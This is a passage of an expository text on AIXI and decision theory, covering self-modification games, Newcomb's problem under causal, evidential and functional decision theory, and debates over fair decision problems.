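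In the Precommitment game with the direct connection, AIXI*tl* would lose even if we gave it Omega's source code before the first round, because it would still have no command that could produce the right pattern. No amount of information would be enough to fix this, whereas in the heaven-and-hell example one bit would have been enough to make AIXI perform as well as the informed agent.

The objection is stronger against Soares's suggestion that an ideal self-modifying agent should learn to win. He expects such an agent to work out what Omega requires after enough rounds, especially since Rob can read Omega's program, but he does not present an agent that does this. A learner that starts with no knowledge and can overwrite its own program may destroy itself before it learns which changes are safe.

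Hutter makes a similar point about robots. A robot may work perfectly until its battery is almost empty, then stop for good before it can learn to recharge. He concludes that an autonomous robot needs some built-in abilities to survive, just as animals have reflexes and protected childhoods. A self-modifying Rob would likewise need some protection for its program from the start. The Precommitment game shows only that a better program than AIXI*tl* exists for this machine, not that a better general learner exists.

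### Humans can't rewrite their brains either

People would do badly in a human version of the Precommitment game. Suppose a doctor will treat a patient only if a brain scan shows a particular pattern of activity. The patient can try thinking about different things, but cannot control individual neurons. If we don't consider this inability a failure of human intelligence, it may seem unfair to hold a similar one against AIXI*tl*.

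Soares answers that a human limitation is no reason to accept the same limitation in an ideal agent. His answer works against the claim that AIXI*tl* is superior to every other program of limited size and time, because that claim does not depend on what people can do. The comparison with humans would matter more if the question were whether AIXI*tl* could reach human-level performance.

Humans also have an advantage over AIXI*tl* in the HeatingUp game. A person cannot stop their brain from giving off heat, but they can sit in a cold bath or decide not to work on a difficult problem. AIXI*tl* performs roughly the same enormous calculation before every action, however easy the decision is.

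Critics also object that other agents almost never read our source code or reward us for what is in our memory. Soares concedes that such situations may be rare. The games are still counterexamples to a claim about all bounded programs inside the world, since one exception is enough to refute it. They are much weaker evidence about how often a machine running AIXI*tl* would lose to a smaller program in practice.

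### AIXI itself has no code to read

AIXI is uncomputable, so there is no program for Rob's registers to store or for Omega to inspect, and no processor that could heat up while running it. Soares extends his result to AIXI by imagining a version of Botworld that contains uncomputable machines. If Rob ran AIXI there, AIXI would still fail the Precommitment game because it would control only the output register.

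The reply therefore defends AIXI only in worlds where every machine is computable, and it does not help AIXI*tl*, which has a program and uses computing time. It also means that the result depends on how someone approximates AIXI. The Monte Carlo version of AIXI from the previous section plans by simulating a chosen number of futures. A designer could let such a program decide how many futures to simulate, so that it could learn to simulate fewer when Omega is measuring its temperature.

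One proposal extends this idea by dividing the agent into two parts. An inner part, modelled on AIXI, would choose which calculations an outer part performs and observe the results along with its ordinary percepts. The agent could then learn to put a particular program in its outer part when another agent demands one, much as a person can direct their attention without controlling each neuron. The inner part would still run a program the agent could not change, and it would still give off some heat while choosing the outer part's calculations.

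## A predictor in the environment: AIXI and Newcomb's problem

In the Precommitment game, Omega checks how a robot has arranged its memory, whereas the predictor in Newcomb's problem considers only what the agent will choose. Newcomb's problem is named after the physicist William Newcomb, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed it in print in 1969.

The agent faces two boxes. A transparent box holds \$1,000, and an opaque box holds either \$1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). A predictor who is usually right has already forecast the choice, putting the million in the opaque box if the forecast was one-boxing and leaving the box empty if it was two-boxing. The agent knows all of this.

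| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | \$1,000,000 | \$0 |
| Take both | \$1,001,000 | \$1,000 |

*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) states conditions that most discussions leave out. Nobody can change the contents of the boxes after the forecast, and the agent then has plenty of time to think. Only the money from this one round matters, so the agent has no reason to build a reputation for one-boxing.

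### Causal and evidential decision theory

Evidential decision theory (EDT) treats an action as evidence about the state of the world. Causal decision theory (CDT) counts only what the action brings about. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, express the difference through a hidden state *s*, which here is whether the opaque box is full. Both theories choose the action *a* with the highest expected payoff, but they use different probabilities for *s*:

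$$\text{EDT: }\sum_s P(s\mid a)\,u(s,a)\qquad\qquad\text{CDT: }\sum_s P(s)\,u(s,a)$$

Here $u(s,a)$ is the payoff in the table. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice the agent makes, and the agent initially thinks the box is as likely to be full as empty.

Under EDT, if the agent one-boxes, the box is 99% likely to be full, so one-boxing is worth 0.99 × \$1,000,000 = \$990,000. If the agent two-boxes, the box is 99% likely to be empty, so two-boxing is worth 0.99 × \$1,000 + 0.01 × \$1,001,000 = \$11,000. EDT therefore recommends one-boxing.

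Under CDT, the choice cannot affect the contents, so the probability of a full box stays at 50%. One-boxing has an expected value of \$500,000 and two-boxing \$501,000. A different starting probability would change both figures but not the \$1,000 gap, so CDT recommends two-boxing however accurate the predictor is.

EDT switches to two-boxing only if the predictor's accuracy falls to 50.05% or less. Everitt and colleagues infer that such problems may be common, since people's spouses and employers often predict them better than chance. A predictor of an AI system might even have the system's source code.

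Against the 99% predictor, EDT agents win \$990,000 on average and CDT agents win \$11,000. Many philosophers still defend two-boxing, because it pays \$1,000 more whatever is in the box. In a 2009 survey that Everitt and colleagues cite, 31.4% of philosophers favoured two-boxing and 21.3% favoured one-boxing.

EDT does worse in another of their examples. A parasite makes people more likely to pet cats. Having the parasite lowers utility by 10, while petting a kitten raises it by 1. Suppose 60% of people who pet the kitten have the parasite, compared with 40% of those who don't. Under EDT, the expected utility is 1 − 6 = −5 for petting and −4 for not petting, so EDT recommends not petting. But petting doesn't cause the parasite, so anyone who refrains loses 1 unit of utility. Everitt and colleagues judge a theory by how much utility its agent ends up with, and neither theory is satisfactory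 by that standard. Philosophers dispute, however, whether Newcomb's problem is a fair test of the two.

### Replacing the predictor with a machine

Newcomb's problem may not fit AIXI's setup. In Hutter's definition, a percept depends on the history and the latest action, but not on the policy that produced the action. A predictor who studies how the agent chooses seems to require percepts that depend on the policy.

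The timing of the percept provides a way around this. If the agent sees the contents only after choosing, a perfect predictor produces these results:

| Action | Percept |
|---|---|
| Take one box | \$1,000,000 |
| Take both | \$1,000 |

A machine that waits for the choice and then fills the box accordingly produces the same table as a predictor. An agent that interacts with the world only through actions and percepts can never tell the two apart. To match a predictor with 99% accuracy, the machine can make a random error in one round out of 100.

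The machine's program is short and doesn't have to compute what AIXI will do, as a predictor would. AIXI's hypothesis class therefore contains an environment that matches the perfect predictor's behaviour, even though no program in the class could predict AIXI.

A defender of two-boxing will object that the machine has replaced Newcomb's problem with an easier one, because the choice now causes the money to appear. The choice does cause this, but AIXI's equation describes the environment only by the probability of each percept after each action. If these probabilities stay the same, the causal order inside the environment makes no difference to AIXI.

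AIXI's choice depends on how its hypotheses divide up the uncertainty. Suppose it considers only two programs, one where the box is always full and one where it is always empty, and gives them equal weight. It then expects \$500,000 from taking one box and \$501,000 from taking both, so it takes both. If it considers only the machine with 99% accuracy, it expects \$990,000 from taking one box and \$11,000 from taking both, so it takes one.

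### What AIXI learns over repeated rounds

Suppose AIXI plays against a perfect predictor for *n* rounds and considers two environments possible, one with the predictor and one in which the opaque box is always empty. If AIXI takes both boxes in every round, it receives \$1,000 each time. This result is certain in both environments, so AIXI, like the agent that never pulled the untested lever, never gets evidence that favours one over the other.

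However, one trial of one-boxing costs at most \$1,000, while success would be worth \$999,000 more in every remaining round. If *p* is AIXI's probability for the machine, then trying is worthwhile when

$$p>\frac{1}{999n+1}$$

With 1,000 rounds to play, a probability of about one in a million that the box will be full if AIXI takes only that box is enough for AIXI to try it. The predictor foresees the trial and fills the box, so AIXI receives the million. This eliminates the world with the empty box from AIXI's mixture, and AIXI takes one box from then on.

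The trial also rules out an environment that fills the box by copying the agent's previous choice. AIXI took both boxes in the previous round, so such an environment would have left the box empty.

AIXI one-boxes even in the last round, when it has no future predictions to influence. A causal reasoner who knew that the predictor had already filled the box would take both boxes. The predictor would foresee that too, so the causal reasoner would receive \$1,000 while AIXI received \$1,000,000.

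This result depends on AIXI's prior. A dogmatic prior like the one Leike and Hutter construct could make AIXI expect permanent ruin if it one-boxes, so that it never tries one-boxing.

### A single round

With only one round and no relevant experience, the same formula gives a threshold of 1 in 1,000. AIXI one-boxes if it assigns the machine a higher probability than that, provided that the box contents don't depend on the choice in any other environment.

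But AIXI's hypothesis class also contains a contrary machine, which fills the box only for agents that take both. If this machine has probability *c*, taking one box is better when *p* − *c* is greater than 0.001. The two programs differ by little more than swapping the actions, so they may have the same length and weight. In that case AIXI takes both boxes. On a slightly different reference machine, it might take only one.

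Experience of the world doesn't necessarily favour one-boxing either. Suppose AIXI has learned that objects in closed boxes stay as they are, and has watched the predictor forecast a thousand other people's choices. A program for ordinary physics explains all of this. The program would need an extra rule to make the contents match AIXI's own choice. If the rule adds 10 bits, the longer program has 1/1,024 of the simpler one's weight, which is just below the threshold, so AIXI takes both boxes. With a 9-bit rule, AIXI would take only one.

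### When the box is transparent

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts the million in the second box if and only if the agent would take just that box after seeing it full.

The machine can't reproduce this version, because the agent sees the contents before it acts. A percept in Hutter's setup cannot depend on a later action, let alone on what the agent would have done after a different percept. Here, an agent that would leave the \$1,000 behind sees a full box and one that would take both sees an empty box, before either has acted, so no single environment $\mu$ describes the problem for both agents.

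Someone could write an environment that runs a copy of a computable agent's program, but no computable environment can do this for AIXI. Each computable agent would have its own environment.

If AIXI saw a full box in a single round, it would expect \$1,001,000 from taking both and \$1,000,000 from taking one, so it would take both. A perfect predictor foresees this and leaves the box empty, so AIXI gets \$1,000. An agent committed to leaving the \$1,000 behind gets \$1,000,000. The earlier comparison with the informed agent doesn't show this loss, because an agent that knew the contents would also take both.

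Repeating the problem can help AIXI. With many rounds left, AIXI might leave the \$1,000 behind to test whether this keeps later boxes full, and a predictor who foresaw this would fill the box. In the last round the test has no value, so AIXI would take both boxes if it saw a full one, and the predictor would leave the box empty.

### Choosing over time

Everitt and colleagues extend CDT and EDT to agents that act and observe in turn. Their model includes a hidden state *s*, which may influence the agent's actions as well as its percepts. An agent estimates the probability of *s* from its history *h*, and the theories differ in what else they count as evidence:

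- Sequential causal decision theory uses $\mu(s\mid h)$, so the next action provides no evidence.
- Sequential action-evidential decision theory uses $\mu(s\mid h,a_t)$, which includes the next action.
- Sequential policy-evidential decision theory uses $\mu(s\mid h,\pi)$, which includes everything the agent plans to do in every possible future.

Everitt and colleagues prove that adding future causal interventions does not change what the agent expects to observe next, so causal decision theory has only one version.

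In one of their examples, the agent can look into the opaque box before choosing. The predictor has an accuracy of 99%, and the theories assign these values to four of the possible policies:

| Policy | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look, take one | \$500,000 | \$990,000 | \$500,000 |
| Look, take both | \$501,000 | \$11,000 | \$501,000 |
| Don't look, take one | \$990,000 | \$990,000 | \$500,000 |
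| Don't look, take both | \$11,000 | \$11,000 | \$501,000 |

Both evidential agents choose not to look, and then take one box. The policy-evidential agent values looking and then taking one box just as highly, but it knows that it would not follow through, because after seeing a full box it would prefer to take both. The causal agent takes both boxes whether or not it looks, so it is indifferent to looking.

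AIXI belongs closest to the causal version. After a history *h*, it calculates the probability of the next percept as

$$\sum_\nu w(\nu\mid h)\,\nu(e_t\mid h,a_t)$$

In AIXI, the environment $\nu$ takes the place of the hidden state, and its weight $w(\nu\mid h)$ doesn't depend on the action under consideration. AIXI is even less evidential than the causal agent in one respect. In Everitt and colleagues' model, past actions are evidence about the hidden state, so a causal agent that had just petted a kitten would assign a higher probability to having the parasite. AIXI assigns no probabilities to its own actions, so it updates its beliefs only on the percepts that follow them.

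AIXI can still behave like an evidential agent. Everitt and colleagues show that the causal and action-evidential theories agree when there is only one possible hidden state. A modeller can also turn uncertainty about a hidden state into chance within the environment, without changing the probability of any action or percept. This can change the causal agent's choice but not the action-evidential agent's. Everitt and colleagues consider where to put the uncertainty an open question.

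Experience helps AIXI settle where to place the uncertainty. After many rounds of the looking game, it would learn that one-boxing without looking earns about \$990,000. Looking would earn only about \$11,000, because the predictor would usually foresee that AIXI would then take both boxes. An experienced AIXI would refuse to look, as the evidential agents do, even though its equation is still causal in form.

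### An impossibility theorem that AIXI escapes

A more hostile predictor can exploit an agent's beliefs about itself. *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (Hoang, 2020) separates the part of an agent that forms beliefs from the part that makes decisions. The belief-forming part cannot be certain what the decision-making part will do, so it gives every possible choice some probability.

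Suppose Alice must choose one of four boxes. She believes she will choose them with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. Omega knows these probabilities and puts a reward in the first box whose probability is at most 1/4, which is the third. Alice also knows Omega's rule, so she knows where the reward is, yet she believes there is an 80% chance that she will choose another box. If she became confident that she would choose the third box, Omega would put the reward in a different one.

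In the general version, Alice has *n* boxes. At least one must have a probability of at most 1/*n*, so Omega can always apply the rule. Alice therefore gives a probability of at least 1 − 1/*n* to a choice that is bad by her own estimate. Hoang concludes that no decision procedure can guarantee the choice with the highest expected reward in every problem.

The theorem does not apply to AIXI. In AIXI's setup, once an action is given, the expected reward cannot depend on how likely the agent thought that action was:

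$$\mathbb E[R\mid X\wedge \mathbb P[X]=p]=\mathbb E[R\mid X\wedge \mathbb P[X]=q]$$

Here *X* is the action, *R* is the reward, and *p* and *q* are any two probabilities the agent might have assigned to *X*. Omega's rule violates this equation, so no environment in AIXI's class can implement that rule.

AIXI thus avoids the problem because its setup excludes it, not because AIXI has a better way of choosing. Hoang adds that the restriction seems unrealistic for an agent that is part of its environment, where someone else could analyse it. For example, Omega could run a copy of AIXI*tl*, see which box it was about to choose, and put the reward in another. AIXI*tl* would miss the reward every time, while an agent that rolled a fair four-sided die would find it in a quarter of the rounds, provided Omega couldn't predict the die.

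In Hoang's analysis of Newcomb's problem, the right choice also depends on what the predictor knows. Omega estimates the probability that Alice will one-box and uses that estimate as the probability of filling the opaque box. If Omega has no more information than Alice, and she thinks she is 60% likely to one-box, then the box has a 60% chance of being full whatever she chooses, and she should take both boxes. If she believes that Omega knows far more about her decision than she does, her choice is strong evidence about Omega's estimate, and she should take only the opaque box.

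### Could the agent be the prediction?

Some defenders of AIXI reply that a causal agent would one-box in practice. To predict what a complicated program will choose, the predictor usually has to run a copy of it. The copy then faces the same choice as the original, and neither can tell which it is. If the agent is the copy, its choice determines whether the predictor fills the box.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, calculate the size of this effect. Suppose the agent thinks it is equally likely to be the copy or the original. Under CDT, one-boxing gains \$1,000,000 if the agent is the copy and loses \$1,000 if it is the original, for an average gain of \$499,500. One-boxing is better than two-boxing whenever the chance of being the copy is above 1 in 1,001.

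The reply also works for some imperfect predictors. Cooper and colleagues consider one with 75% accuracy, which tosses a coin to decide whether to run a copy of the agent or fill the box at random. Philosophers disagree about what probability an agent in this position should assign to being the copy. One method gives 1/4 and another gives 1/3, but CDT recommends one-boxing with either.

Neal accepts the reply only for almost perfect predictors, which he argues must simulate the agent's thoughts. Other predictors, he says, rely on statistical patterns in what people do. These create no copy that the agent could be, and Neal argues that two-boxing is then correct. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent could perhaps identify with a prediction even when nobody runs a copy, since the prediction matches its behaviour. But they also show that when the prediction changes abruptly with small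 changes in the agent's policy, sometimes no reasonable belief about being a copy always makes CDT agree with the policy the agent would have committed to in advance.

The calculation above assumes that the copy wants the original to receive the million, but AIXI maximises the reward in its own percepts. Suppose that the predictor switches the copy off as soon as it has chosen. A copy of AIXI would then receive no reward whatever it chose, so AIXI's decision would depend only on what it would receive as the original, and the original receives \$1,000 more by two-boxing.

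The copy could care about the outcome if it went on to receive the money. But AIXI's equation uses its whole history, so the copy would remember having already chosen once, and the second choice would no longer look like the first. A designer could erase the memory or reward the copy for the original's winnings, but either would be an addition to AIXI. The reply shows that a causal agent with suitable goals may one-box, but not that AIXI does so for this reason. The machine hypothesis, in which a single action determines both the contents and the payoff, is what could lead AIXI to one-box.

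### A predictor that reads the policy

An environment is policy-dependent if its rewards or responses depend on the agent's policy and not only on the actions the agent takes. A forecast based on the policy is the same as a forecast of the action if the policy never randomises, as is the case for AIXI, but the two can differ if it does.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee et al., 2026) tests an infra-Bayesian agent on a policy-dependent version of Newcomb's problem. Such an agent uses ordinary probabilities where it has grounds for them, and otherwise keeps a set of possible environments without weighting them. It chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across these environments.

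The transparent box held \$1, and the opaque box held \$10 or nothing. The agent chose a probability *p* of one-boxing. The predictor read *p* and forecast one-boxing with probability

$$p(2\alpha-1)+(1-\alpha)$$

where *α* is its accuracy. With *α* = 1, the predictor forecast one-boxing as often as the agent one-boxed, and with *α* = 0.5 it guessed at random. Working through the payoffs gives an average reward of

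$$(20\alpha-11)\,p+11-10\alpha$$

One-boxing is therefore best when *α* is above 0.55, and two-boxing is best below it. At an accuracy of 0.75, always one-boxing earns \$7.50 and always two-boxing earns \$3.50. In results averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent chose the best policy at each accuracy and earned the corresponding reward.

Aryal and colleagues conclude that their agent outperforms classical decision theories on this problem. But they discuss CDT and EDT only in prose, without running agents that use them, and they acknowledge that EDT also one-boxes. Their agent had nothing to learn, because they gave it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy. When the agent considers only one environment, its worst-case rule reduces to ordinary expected reward, so any agent that compared whole policies with the same information would have made the same choices. AIXI would have to learn the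 payoffs, but it could reach the same average, since the machine with the same accuracy also pays \$7.50 and \$3.50.

The problem is harder for a learner that randomises and compares the average reward of each action. Against a perfect predictor that reads *p*, the agent's probability of one-boxing, the opaque box contains \$10*p* on average, whichever action the agent draws. Two-boxing therefore always looks better by \$1. A learner that learns from this difference drifts towards two-boxing and ends up with about \$1 per round instead of \$10. Aryal and colleagues cite a 2021 proof by James Bell, Skalse and two others that learners of this kind can converge only to ratifiable policies. A policy is ratifiable if no other action looks better once the environment has responded to that policy. One-boxing is not ratifiable, because if the predictor expects the agent to one-box, the agent could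 get \$11 by taking both boxes.

AIXI avoids this drift because a perfect predictor also foresees its experiments. But AIXI loses reward in other policy-dependent problems because it never randomises. In Death in Damascus, the agent chooses between two cities, and Death waits in the one that the predictor names. A perfect predictor catches every agent with a fixed choice, while an agent that tosses a coin whose result the predictor can't foresee escapes half the time. Aryal and colleagues report that their approach also finds the best policy in problems of this kind, some of which require randomising. In AIXI's setup, the value of a random choice is the average of the values of the actions it might select, so it can't exceed the value of the best one. AIXI would toss the coin only if the environment offered the toss as a separate action.

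## When a decision problem is fair to every theory

One-boxers usually end up far richer than two-boxers in Newcomb's problem, so they like to ask two-boxers why, if they are so smart, they aren't rich. The philosopher David Lewis took the title of *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) from this taunt. The serious argument behind the taunt is that if followers of one theory reliably end up richer than followers of another, the best explanation may be that the first theory gives better advice.

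Causal theorists answer that the two groups received different offers. Allan Gibbard and William Harper gave this answer in 1978, and Lewis and James Joyce later endorsed it. Most one-boxers face a full box, and most two-boxers face an empty one. A two-boxer with an empty box wins \$1,000, which is the most they could have won. A one-boxer with a full box wins \$1,000,000 but could have won \$1,001,000 by taking both boxes.

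In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells supports this answer with a variant in which an observer fills the opaque box for anyone who seems to have blue eyes. If blue-eyed people happen to take one box and green-eyed people take both, the one-boxers get richer, but only because of their eyes. Wells then supposes that Newcomb's predictor relies on a brain scan that detects a property one-boxers tend to have. On his view, this predictor rewards that property just as the observer rewards blue eyes.

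*Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem* (Ahmed, 2019) calls the causal theorists' answer the "opportunity defence" and challenges it with a case from the debate about free will. Jones can press button M, which normally pays nothing, or button O, which pays \$1,000. He never chooses M unless a certain pattern first appears in his brain. Black has implanted a chip that detects this pattern, and whenever it appears, he makes both buttons pay an extra million. Jones presses O and gets \$1,000. Ahmed argues that Jones could have pressed M, but could not have pressed M without getting the million, so he did have an opportunity to become rich. The argument depends on the premise that Black's readiness to step in removes an opportunity even if he never acts. Causal theorists can reject that premise, but philosophers often rely on it in discussions of moral responsibility.

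### A contest with equal opportunities

Lewis doubted that anyone could devise a problem that puts one-boxers at the disadvantage two-boxers face in Newcomb's problem. Suppose a predictor announces a large reward for whichever choice EDT forbids. Making that choice would then be good evidence of a reward, so EDT would recommend it. Lewis concluded that the story was contradictory.

Wells avoids the contradiction with a game in which nobody rewards a choice in advance. A fair coin decides whether a box contains a check for \$6,000 or an invoice for \$4,000. The agent can take the box for free or pay \$3,000 for it. The payment buys nothing extra, so taking the box for free always leaves the agent \$3,000 better off than paying does.

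After the coin toss, a predictor forecasts whether the agent will pay for the box, then sets a light. The light is on if the box holds the check and the forecast is "free". It is off if the box holds the invoice and the forecast is "pay". In the other two cases, a second coin toss sets the light. The agent can look at the light before choosing, or pay \$2,000 to choose without looking.

With a perfect predictor, EDT assigns these values after the agent looks:

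| Light | Pay for the box | Take it for free |
|---|---|---|
| On | \$3,000 | \$2,667 |
| Off | −\$3,667 | −\$4,000 |

If the light is on and the agent pays, the forecast must have been "pay", and with that forecast the light is on only if the box holds the check. If the agent takes the box for free, the chance of a check is two in three. Paying also seems better when the light is off, so an evidential agent who looks at the light will always pay for the box.

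Before looking, the same agent values paying at −\$2,000 and taking the box for free at \$1,000. It knows that seeing the light would change its choice, so it pays the \$2,000 fee to avoid looking and loses \$1,000 per game on average. A causal agent looks, takes the box for free and gains \$1,000 per game. The coin gives both agents the same chance of a check, so Wells concludes that the difference comes from their decisions.

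Evidential agents would do as well as causal agents if they could commit in advance to looking and then taking the box for free. Wells replies that causal agents cannot commit in advance either, and still earn more.

Ahmed answered Wells in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* (2020). He argues that Wells's example could describe any of four decision problems, and that evidential agents do at least as well as causal agents in each. He also offers a case in which, he claims, causal agents have the same opportunities as evidential agents but end up poorer.

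Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, reports that Ahmed's main complaint about Wells's game is that the two agents start with different evidence. The evidential agent knows that it would pay for the box after looking, and the causal agent knows that it would not. Weatherson replies that Newcomb's problem has the same feature, since a two-boxer who knows its own theory expects an empty box and a one-boxer who knows its own theory expects a full one. If this difference makes Wells's comparison unfair, it also makes the original argument from riches unfair.

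Weatherson adds a game in which the agents' beliefs don't differ in this way. An agent sees the result of a fair coin toss and announces "up" or "down". A demon who has predicted the agent's strategy hears the announcement and guesses how the coin landed. These are the agent's payoffs:

| Coin | Announcement | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Up | 40 | 400 |
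| Heads | Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails | Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails | Down | 0 | 44 |

Every theory recommends "up" after heads. After tails, EDT recommends "down", because an agent who predictably says "down" gets 44, while one who predictably says "up" averages 34 (40 or 28 with equal probability). An evidential agent's announcements therefore reveal how the coin landed, so the demon always guesses correctly and the agent averages 42. A causal theory by Dmitri Gallow recommends "up" after tails as well. The demon then learns nothing and has to guess at random, so the agent averages 127.

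The result depends on the payoff of 400. If it were below 60, the evidential agent would earn more on average, although both theories would still recommend the same choices as before. That payoff is available only after heads, when the two theories recommend the same choice. Weatherson concludes that evidentialists cannot use the argument from riches, and suspects that the same is true of any theory that evaluates a choice only by what can still happen. In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow has a two-boxer argue instead that a rational agent creates more wealth in the long run but doesn't necessarily end up with more.

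### Functional decision theory and fair problems

Weatherson leaves open whether other kinds of theory can use the argument. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposes one that does. Functional decision theory (FDT) treats a decision as the output of a mathematical function, and recommends the output that would have the best consequences overall, counting every place where something computes or accurately models that function. The paper compares an agent and a good predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which give the same answer to the same sum although neither affects the other.

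In Newcomb's problem, an FDT agent therefore assumes that the forecast would have been different if it had chosen differently, so it takes one box and does better than a causal agent. In the earlier example of the parasite that makes people like cats, the parasite does not model anyone's decision, so an FDT agent pets the kitten and does better than an evidential agent.

Yudkowsky and Soares restrict their claim to fair problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in the problem at hand. They do this because someone could design a problem that rewards a bad theory, as a sceptic might say Newcomb's problem does. Their example is "alphabetical decision theory", which always picks the option that comes first in the alphabet. A predictor who paid only the followers of this theory would make them rich.

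This criterion excludes a mind reader who gives \$1,000,000 to anyone who follows EDT, because the reward depends on how the agent decides. It also excludes a mind reader who pays agents for being the kind that would two-box in Newcomb's problem, because that reward depends on behaviour in a different problem. Newcomb's problem itself meets the criterion, because its predictor pays anyone who predictably takes one box, whatever their reason. Causal decision theorists can still object that the agent's choice cannot influence a prediction that has already been made.

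"Behaviour" here includes what an agent would do in a situation that may never arise. In one of Yudkowsky and Soares's examples, a blackmailer can start a program that will publish a secret unless the victim pays \$1,000. Publication would cost the victim \$1,000,000. The blackmailer starts the program and sends a letter only after predicting that the victim would pay. Causal and evidential agents pay when the letter arrives, so they receive letters. An FDT agent refuses. If the blackmailer mistakenly threatens it 0.09% of the time, refusing costs it \$900 on average, compared with \$1,000 for an agent who always pays.

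The blackmail problem is fair by this criterion, but it doesn't fit AIXI's setup because the letter arrives before the agent acts and depends on what the agent would do. Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes doesn't fit for the same reason. The criterion is less definite about the Precommitment game, in which Omega pays for the contents of a robot's registers. That game is fair only if arranging one's own registers counts as behaviour.

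Yudkowsky and Soares say they have not defined fairness precisely. Suppose someone keeps a copy of Fiona, their name for an FDT agent, and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. Fiona always loses this game, but other agents can win. They think it is unfair to compare her with Carl, a causal agent, in this game. They would rather compare her result with Carl's result in a game that punishes acting like Carl. But they have no general method for turning a problem that is unfair to one theory into a matching problem that is unfair to another.

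### Skalse's two boxes

Skalse uses this difficulty to argue against every decision theory. An agent may take either a transparent box holding \$1,000 or a closed box, but not both. The closed box holds \$2,000 if a particular theory, X, forbids taking it, and is empty if X permits taking it. The agent knows this rule.

| X permits | Closed box | Follower of X gets | Rival's choice and result |
|---|---|---|---|
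| Only the transparent box | \$2,000 | \$1,000 | Closed box, \$2,000 |
| Only the closed box | Empty | \$0 | Transparent box, \$1,000 |
| Either box | Empty | \$1,000 or \$0 | Transparent box, \$1,000 |

In the third case, a follower of X who takes the transparent box does as well as anyone. But X also permits taking the closed box, which is empty, so following X does not guarantee the best result. An agent that tosses a coin to choose averages only \$500. Adding a clause to X that settles the choice would create a new theory, and a builder could design a new problem against it. If a theory's advice depends on the agent's prior, the builder can take the prior into account as well.

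The opportunity defence does not apply to Skalse's problem, because every agent finds the same contents and the payoff depends only on which box the agent takes. The builder does not need to know who will play or which theory the player follows. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, a one-boxer usually finds a million where a two-boxer finds nothing.

FDT can lose this game even if its follower has accurate beliefs. In the problem built against FDT, Fiona reasons that if FDT chose the closed box, the box would be empty. So she takes the transparent box and gets \$1,000, even though she correctly believes that the closed box is full. Carl knows what FDT recommends, so he takes the closed box and gets \$2,000. Both of Yudkowsky and Soares's conditions for fairness appear to hold, so they need a stricter definition to exclude the problem. Under the comparison they prefer, each agent would play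 the game built against its own theory, and neither could get more than \$1,000.

Carl has a different difficulty in the game built against CDT, where he cannot be certain of the closed box's contents and also be right. If he believes that the box is full, CDT recommends taking it, which means that it is empty. If he believes that it is empty, CDT recommends leaving it, which means that it is full.

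Skalse considers three responses to his argument. The first is to exclude the problem as unfair, but this requires a principle that rules it out. The game is winnable, and nobody gets less for following X, since a follower of another theory who takes the same box gets the same amount.

Another response is that followers of X and of its rival do not face the same problem. An agent who knows that it follows X can infer something about the closed box from its own choice, while a follower of another theory cannot. Their situations are therefore not epistemically equivalent, although they are physically and experientially equivalent. If a fair comparison requires epistemic equivalence, X has not lost to anyone. But agents in Newcomb's problem who know their own theories can also predict their choices and infer what the opaque box contains. We must then give up many comparisons in that problem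 too, and one-boxers who use this response can no longer rely on the argument from riches.

The remaining response is that X gives the right advice even though its followers earn less. If X recommends the transparent box, its followers get \$1,000, whereas they would get nothing if it recommended the closed box. But the rival who takes the closed box and gets \$2,000 doesn't seem to be making a mistake. Both choices can be right only if the rational action depends on which theory the agent already follows. Skalse suspects this amounts to saying that the two agents face different problems.

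### Building the game against AIXI

To set up the game, the builder has to work out what X permits. Skalse assumes that this is possible if an agent can use X. AIXI is an exception because it is precisely defined but no computer can run it.

The construction works in every round against a computable policy such as AIXI*tl*. The environment runs AIXI*tl* on the history so far and fills the closed box only if AIXI*tl* will leave it. AIXI*tl* never gets more than \$1,000 in a round. An agent that works out what AIXI*tl* would do and does the opposite gets at least \$1,000 in every round, and \$2,000 whenever AIXI*tl* would leave the closed box.

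No program can apply this rule to AIXI after every possible history, because it would have to compute AIXI's choices. AIXI's hypothesis class therefore contains no environment that does so.

This gives AIXI little protection in a single round. Suppose the closed box is full in one short program and empty in another. AIXI takes the closed box if it assigns a higher probability to the box being full than to it being empty. If it takes the box, it gets nothing in the environment where the box is empty, and a rival could get \$1,000 there. If it doesn't, it gets \$1,000 in the environment where the box is full, and a rival could get \$2,000 there. AIXI therefore does worse than a rival could in one of the two environments, even if no one computes its choice. For a game of 1,000 rounds, a program could contain a list of 1,000 suitable answers.

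AIXI can even lose every round of an endless game to a program that always fills the closed box, if AIXI's prior leads it to take the transparent box every time and never open the closed one. An agent that never tries the better of two levers fails in the same way.

Suppose that a predictor more powerful than any computer could foresee AIXI's choices and apply Skalse's rule in every round, showing the contents afterwards. The closed box would be empty whenever AIXI took it and full whenever AIXI left it. A simple machine that waits for the choice before filling the box would produce the same percepts, so AIXI could come to believe that it faces such a machine and settle for \$1,000 per round. This belief would be false, since an agent that unexpectedly took the closed box would find \$2,000. But AIXI could never discover its mistake, because the predictor would foresee every test and leave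 the box empty.

AIXI's limited protection comes from the setup, which allows the agent to be uncomputable but requires its environments to be computable. The protection doesn't depend on the agent choosing well. An agent that takes the closed box in round *n* exactly when the *n*th computer program halts makes no attempt to earn reward, yet no program could foil it in every round either.

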